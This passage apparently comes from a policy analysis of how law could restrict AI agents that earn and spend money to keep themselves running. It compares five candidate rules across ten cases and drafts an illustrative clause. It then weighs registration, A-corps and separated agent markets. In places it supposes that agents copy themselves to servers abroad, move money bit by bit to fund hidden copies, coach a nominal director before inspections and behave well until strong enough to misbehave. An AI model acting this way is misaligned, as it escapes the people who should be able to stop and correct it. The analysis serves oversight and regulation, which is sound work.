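Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents could matter even if they remained rare, because early computer viruses and networks of hijacked machines also began at the fringe. They also think control by cloud providers and governments would make such agents less common but not impossible. In the case of Automaton, for example, a government could order Conway to shut down every automaton on its servers, and that would probably stop nearly all of them. It would not stop a modified copy on a server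 in another country if the copy earned enough to pay for the server.

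## Where a ban could draw the line, tested on ten cases

Most agents don't share a single host as Conway's automatons do. They run on the same clouds as ordinary businesses, so a ban on them would need a general rule. One argument holds that no such rule can work. It makes four claims:

1. A useful ban has to cover lawful earning, because honest income can keep an agent running as well as stolen money can.
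2. Commercial agents also earn and spend lawfully, without a person approving each step.
3. A single transaction looks the same whichever kind of agent makes it.
4. A rule has only transactions to go on.

If all of these are true, any rule that stops the student's freelancing agent from renting its server also stops the retailer's agent from renting its hour of computing. A ban must then either forbid commerce or allow the resource acquisition it was meant to stop.

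### Objections to the four claims

A supporter of a narrower ban could argue that it need not cover lawful earning. Governments already punish theft and computer break-ins, and honest work for willing customers does no obvious harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add in *How to Count AIs* that an AI system with bad goals would want money regardless of the law. If it has a lawful and predictable way to earn, its money accumulates where authorities can monitor and confiscate it, and it has less to gain from crime. A ban on lawful income would leave it only hidden ways to get money.

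That is a good reason not to outlaw all earning, but only if authorities can watch the money. The student's agent may keep its savings in a wallet with no name attached, and it could spend honest income on a hundred copies of itself. An AI system might also behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, a worry that Arbel and colleagues discuss themselves. So a rule has to cover lawful earning, though it could set conditions instead of forbidding it.

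Few shopping agents today buy without approval. ChatGPT Wallet asks its user to approve each order, and few shoppers have bought anything through an agent yet. A legislature could require approval for every purchase now, before companies come to depend on agents that buy without it. But other software has traded unattended for years. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that trading programs respond to the stock market in fractions of a second. Nobody can approve trades at that speed. A law could exempt these older programs by covering only agents that run on language models, but a trading firm would then lose its exemption if it put a language model in charge of the same trades.

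Sellers could also ask for more information to tell the two orders apart. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry of businesses run by AI. An agent would sign each transaction, and the seller would look up the signature in a fraction of a second. The entry could show that the agent may commit its business to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A cloud provider could then distinguish the retailer's agent from an anonymous wallet, but it still couldn't tell what the server was for. If the student registered, the two orders would differ only in the names attached to them. AP2's mandates have the same limitation.

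The weakest claim is that a rule can rely only on transactions. Banks have to identify customers before opening their accounts, and tax inspectors read a whole year's books. The tools that Clymer and colleagues recommend for detecting misuse of computing also examine more than a single request. An inspector could ask who can sign for an agent's wallet, who can shut down its server, and when somebody last read its logs.

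But the inspector first has to find the operator. Qu and colleagues point out that the case for deterring these agents through regulation depends on authorities being able to identify an owner and hold them responsible for as long as the agent runs. If the creator was anonymous or has disappeared, payments on a public ledger may be the only evidence.

The argument therefore holds against rules that judge one order at a time, and in cases where nobody can find the agent's operator. It doesn't exclude a rule about how identifiable operators set up their agents.

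### Five rules applied to ten cases

This section compares possible rules by the standard that a ban should catch an agent that could keep earning and spending for as long as its money lasted, even though nobody responsible for it was both able to stop it and paying enough attention to know when to. The standard and all the verdicts below are this reference's own analysis.

By that standard, these seven arrangements should stay legal:

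- Confirmed purchase: a ChatGPT Wallet user approves each order.
- Capped shopping agent: a Walmart customer lets an agent spend up to $200 without asking.
- Trading bot: a company's program buys and sells shares in the company's brokerage account, and the company limits its losses.
- Data by x402: a company's agent buys exchange rates from a wallet whose spending limit the company can lower at any time.
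- Extra cloud capacity: an online shop's sales agent rents more servers for itself at busy times, and the shop's takings pay the bill.
- Project Vend: Claudius chooses the stock, and in the shop's second phase a person checks each purchase.
- Reinvesting shop: the agent that runs the T-shirt shop spends the profit on more stock and on its own AI model. The money stays in the owner's bank account, and the owner reads the accounts every month.

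A ban should catch the other three:

- Automaton with an active creator: the program runs on Conway Cloud and earns its keep. Its creator reads the logs daily but has no command to halt it or take back its money.
- Automaton whose creator has gone: the same program runs on, but nobody reads the logs.
- Nominal director: an agent runs the T-shirt company, whose takings pay for the agent's model. The neighbor signs whatever the agent drafts, and the student who owns the company never looks.

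Each of the five concepts can become a rule. Under the permission rule, an agent may spend if a person allowed it to, in advance or at the time. Under the ownership rule, it may spend if the money legally belongs to a person or company. The custody rule bans an agent that can get cryptocurrency payments signed without a person confirming them. The rule on proceeds bans an agent whose earnings pay for the computing it runs on. The rule on stopping bans an agent unless an identified person can halt it, cancel its credentials and freeze its funds, directly or through a company that must follow that person's instructions.

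| Case | Should it be legal? | Permission | Ownership | Custody | Use of proceeds | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed purchase | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Capped shopping agent | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Trading bot | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Data by x402 | Yes | Allows | Allows | Bans (mistake) | Allows | Allows |
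| Extra cloud capacity | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans (mistake) | Allows |
| Project Vend | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, if Anthropic pays for the model | Allows |
| Reinvesting shop | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans (mistake) | Allows |
| Automaton, active creator | No | Allows (mistake) | Allows (mistake) | Bans | Bans | Bans |
| Automaton, creator gone | No | Allows (mistake) | Allows (mistake) | Bans | Bans | Bans |
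| Nominal director | No | Allows (mistake) | Allows (mistake) | Allows (mistake) | Bans | Allows (mistake) |
| Cases wrongly caught | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cases wrongly missed | | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rules on permission and ownership avoid wrongful bans only because they ban none of the ten cases. Every operator gave the agent some instruction, and the law always assigns the money to somebody. A stricter permission rule, requiring a person to approve each purchase, would ban both automatons. But it would also wrongly ban the capped shopping agent, the trading bot, the data purchases, the extra cloud capacity and the reinvesting shop. It would still allow the company with the nominal director, because the neighbor signs everything. The stricter rule would therefore make six mistakes, more than any rule in the table.

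The custody rule wrongly bans the company that buys exchange rates, even though the company can cut off the wallet at any time. It also covers only cryptocurrency, while *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that AI agents have used ordinary financial systems too. The rule therefore misses the nominal director case, where the agent needs no key because it can get money out of the company's bank account by giving the neighbor a document to sign.

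Only the rule on proceeds bans all three cases that should be banned. It also bans ordinary shops, since most businesses pay for their computing out of revenue. An operator could avoid the rule through bookkeeping. If the owner of the reinvesting shop moved all its revenue to a personal account and paid for the model with a personal card, the shop would become legal, though the agent could still do everything it did before.

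The rule on stopping gives the wrong result in one case. The company complies because the neighbor could close its bank account this afternoon, but the neighbor doesn't know there might be a reason to.

This rule also had an advantage from the start, because the standard itself depends on whether somebody can stop the agent. People who mainly fear AIs managing large fortunes, even fortunes that somebody could freeze, would want to ban the reinvesting shop once it grew big enough, and they would probably prefer a rule about size. Others may think that the automaton with an attentive creator is no worse than a shop with an attentive owner. If that case were counted as one that should be legal, the rules on permission, ownership and stopping would each make two mistakes, and the rules on custody and proceeds would each make three. The rule on stopping would then be better than the rules on permission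 and ownership only because it bans something.

The counts also don't show how common each kind of case is. Online shops that buy cloud capacity automatically probably far outnumber automatons, so one mistaken ban in the table could affect thousands of companies.

### An illustrative clause

A law could combine the power to stop an agent with a check that somebody is paying attention. The clause below is only an illustration, and its numbers are placeholders:

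> 1. Nobody may run an AI agent that can spend money unless a named person or company has accepted responsibility for it.
> 2. The responsible person must be able to halt the agent and every copy it starts, cancel its credentials, and freeze or withdraw all the money it can spend.
> 3. The responsible person must limit how much money the agent can hold and how much it can spend on computing each month.
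> 4. The responsible person must review the agent's spending every 90 days. If 90 days pass without a review, the agent's authority to spend ends.
> 5. A company that sells computing to an AI agent must first confirm who the responsible person is.
> 6. Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not apply to an agent that cannot buy computing and has a total spending limit of $500 a month or less.

The confirmed purchase and the capped shopping agent would be exempt from reviews if the customer set a monthly limit. The other five legal arrangements would stay legal if their operators set limits and reviewed the accounts quarterly, which most businesses do anyway. Both automatons would be illegal. The one with an active creator would become legal if Conway added commands to halt it and its copies and to withdraw their money, and if the creator set limits. The clause would therefore permit an agent that funds itself,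 provided somebody stayed in charge of it.

The 90-day limit covers an operator who dies or loses interest. Suppose the student had used a wallet like Coinbase's, where the company signs each payment, and died in March just after a review. Coinbase would stop signing in June, after the agent had spent about $450 on running costs of $150 a month. If the agent had used its own key, nothing would cut off the wallet after 90 days, but under paragraph 5 the cloud provider might still refuse to renew the server.

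The clause still allows the company with the nominal director, because the neighbor would sign a review every 90 days as readily as anything else. It has several other problems:

- Copies. An agent could move money bit by bit to a new wallet and use it to pay for a copy on another server. The operator would then be breaking paragraph 2 without knowing it, and a court would have to decide whether they had been careless.
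- Splitting. Someone who ran 20 agents with limits of $500 each could spend $10,000 a month without a single review. The exemption would have to add up all the agents under one person.
- Definitions. A simple program that rents another server when traffic rises may not count as an AI agent. If the clause covered such programs, it would apply to a great many ordinary websites. If it didn't, an agent could write a simple program and let that do the buying.
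- Size. The responsible person chooses the limit in paragraph 3, so the owner of a successful shop could set it at $1 billion. The clause would also do nothing about two well-supervised agents that agreed to raise their prices together.

A legislature could fix the splitting problem by rewriting a sentence. The problem with copies is harder, because solving it depends on what an operator can find out about an agent that is trying to hide something.

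### Habit, looser limits, and operators who ignore the law

Even a well-drafted clause would weaken if people stopped taking the reviews seriously. Someone who has found nothing wrong in 20 reviews over five years will probably read the next one less carefully. In line with Clymer and colleagues' approach, an inspector could check what the neighbor knows by phoning to ask what the T-shirt company's three largest purchases were last quarter. The agent could prepare the neighbor for such a call, but the neighbor would still learn something about the business.

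The penalty for failing would have to be large. The neighbor earns $1,200 a year for signing. If inspectors questioned one responsible person in 100 each year and always recognized those who were responsible in name only, the fine would have to exceed $120,000 for signing blindly to lose money on average. More inspections would allow smaller fines but would cost more to run.

An inspector would also need to distinguish a nominal director from an owner who leaves an agent alone on purpose. Good Morning America described the founders of Andon Labs as "free to sit back and observe" while Luna runs their store in San Francisco. The neighbor could also claim to be observing, but Andon Labs could show an inspector the last few automatic alerts about Luna's conduct and what its staff did about them.

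Operators may also loosen the limits gradually, with a good reason each time. Suppose a shopkeeper lets an agent spend $200 a month on computing and raises the limit by 25% after every quarter without trouble. After three years the limit is about $2,900, though no single increase seemed risky. Good behavior under a small limit is also weaker evidence of good behavior under a large one, especially if the AI system is behaving well only until it has more to gain. A law could require a second person to approve any limit more than twice the original one. That would slow the increases, although the second person could also start approving them routinely.

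Lawmakers could loosen the rule in the same way. Businesses would ask for a review every 180 days instead of every 90, and they would have years of uneventful reviews to cite. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticized Conway's project for creating agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", according to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*. Doubling the time between reviews would also lengthen that loop, and an agent could misbehave for twice as long before its operator was due to look.

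A more basic objection is that the clause would bind only people who obey the law, a problem Qu and colleagues raise about regulation in general. The retailer would complete its reviews, but someone who launched a modified automaton from a borrowed laptop would not. Honest operators would pay for compliance and might lose business to dishonest ones.

The same is true of most laws to some extent, and the clause would still affect agents that ignored it. Under paragraph 5, a cloud provider would have to refuse any agent without a responsible person, and a host that later discovered such an agent would have grounds to shut it down. There are also far fewer companies selling computing than people who might launch an agent, so authorities could check the sellers more easily.

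Conway Cloud, which sells computing without identity checks, would have to start checking. Bankless notes that nobody has verified whether Conway Cloud can deliver on a meaningful scale. Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses, such as those that help criminals launder money, to want anonymous customers. They expect others to skip the check because it costs money and because not asking lets them claim they didn't know. They suggest making sellers who fail to check jointly liable for the harm an agent does, but an agent could still rent from a seller in a country without that rule.

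### Alternatives to a ban

Governments and companies could instead make automated purchases slower or more expensive. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring automated purchases of computing for unusual patterns, adding costs for fully automated participation, and, in sensitive situations, asking for proof that a person is present. These measures apply to the market an agent uses, so nobody has to find the agent's operator first.

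Small delays in copying could let cloud providers remove copies faster than agents start them. In the earlier example of ten copies, agents started four more a week while providers removed three. If an identity check on new accounts cut new copies to two a week, the same rate of removal would eliminate all ten in ten weeks. An online shop that already had an account could keep buying extra capacity.

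However, the agent could pay somebody to pass the check. Qu and colleagues mention a platform called RentaHuman where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. If a person charged $20 to open an account, the check would in effect be a $20 fee for each copy. The freelancing agent has $50 a month left after its costs, so it could afford two accounts a month, with $10 left toward the new servers. An agent with thousands in savings could easily afford the fee.

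Registration would make operators easier to find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for several tiers of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would record what the agent does, who is responsible for it, what data it can use and how autonomous it is, and in return the operator would get legal protections. The European Union's registry covers only certain high-risk AI systems, and most agents probably fall outside it. Registration there also doesn't restrict what a system does once it is running.

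Arbel and colleagues go much further and propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that identifiable humans own but AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. An agent would need the company's digital certificate to act for it, and could give other agents certificates for narrower tasks, such as purchases of up to $100. The law would eventually require agents to act through an A-corp whenever they did anything economically significant, and require businesses to check their certificates. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

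The proposal handles copies better than the illustrative clause does. Courts would not have to decide whether 17 copies of a model were one agent or 17, because the company that held the money would be liable. A copy that escaped without a certificate would have trouble renting a server, because sellers would have legal protection only when dealing with an A-corp.

But an A-corp could own its computing and pay for its own AI models, which many supporters of a ban want to prevent. Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate badly managed A-corps, so the survivors would tend to be those whose AI managers guarded their assets most carefully. That might be the most worrying part of the plan for somebody who fears that AI systems will gather resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could confiscate the assets or dissolve the company, that other A-corps would have a reason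 to resist a rogue one because they profit from a stable legal system, and that governments could tax A-corps and forbid AI from operating in critical sectors. These answers assume that the government will still be strong enough to enforce such measures once A-corps are a large part of the economy.

Current law would also have to change. Delaware requires company directors to be human, and Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property. Wyoming's and Tennessee's laws on "decentralized autonomous organizations", which people govern through software that counts votes, are a partial precedent.

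Tomašev and colleagues propose at least partly separating the markets where agents trade with one another from the rest of the economy. They call how much each side can affect the other "permeability". They think a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point. Their main worry is that a crash in the agent markets could spread to the rest of the economy. Trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices in 2010, and a market full of AI agents could do something similar to ordinary businesses if the two weren't separated.

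One way to separate the markets is to give agents their own currency. They could trade freely with one another, and regulators would need to supervise only the places where agents exchanged that currency for dollars or computing. Suppose an exchange let each registered agent convert no more than $100 a month. The freelancing agent could sell as much programming as it liked to other agents, but it couldn't cover its $150 in monthly costs, so a person would have to pay the remaining $50 to keep it running. The exchange wouldn't need to know what the agent planned to do with the money, whereas a rule about single purchases fails because it depends on knowing that.

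The exchange limit would fail if agents could buy computing inside their own market, because an agent could then keep itself running without ever using the exchange. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agent currencies could be tied to shared computing so that communities could divide it more fairly, but a government that wanted to prevent self-funding would have to keep computing out of the agents' market. It would also have to limit savings. Some designers of local currencies try to discourage hoarding, and an agent currency could go further by expiring after a few months.

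This plan would be the hardest to introduce. Agents already use dollars, through ordinary cards or stablecoins, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents and people to end up in one connected market by default. No single company or government controls how separate the markets are. A company that moved its agents into a closed market while its competitors didn't would lose customers.

| | Frictions on automated purchases | Registration | Separated markets |
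|---|---|---|---|
| A shop that buys extra cloud capacity | Buys as usual if it already has an account | Registers its agent once | Needs a person to buy the capacity, or a larger exchange limit |
| An automaton whose creator has gone | Finds it harder to start copies but may keep its server | Loses its server if the host checks the registry | Can't convert enough money to pay its bills |
| A company with a nominal director | Has the neighbor pass the checks | Puts the neighbor's and student's names on record | Has the neighbor buy computing in the ordinary market |

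None of the three would stop the company with the nominal director, though registration would give its injured customers somebody to sue. Separated markets work best against the abandoned automaton, because the limit applies even when nobody is watching. But an effective limit would have to be low enough to interfere with the shop's ordinary business.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing their ideas in small supervised pilots first, for example with agents that manage a university's energy supply or a city's delivery vehicles. A pilot with agents that run shops could test the weakest part of the illustrative clause. Researchers could add an unneeded $20 server rental to each shop's accounts and count how many owners noticed it at the next review.
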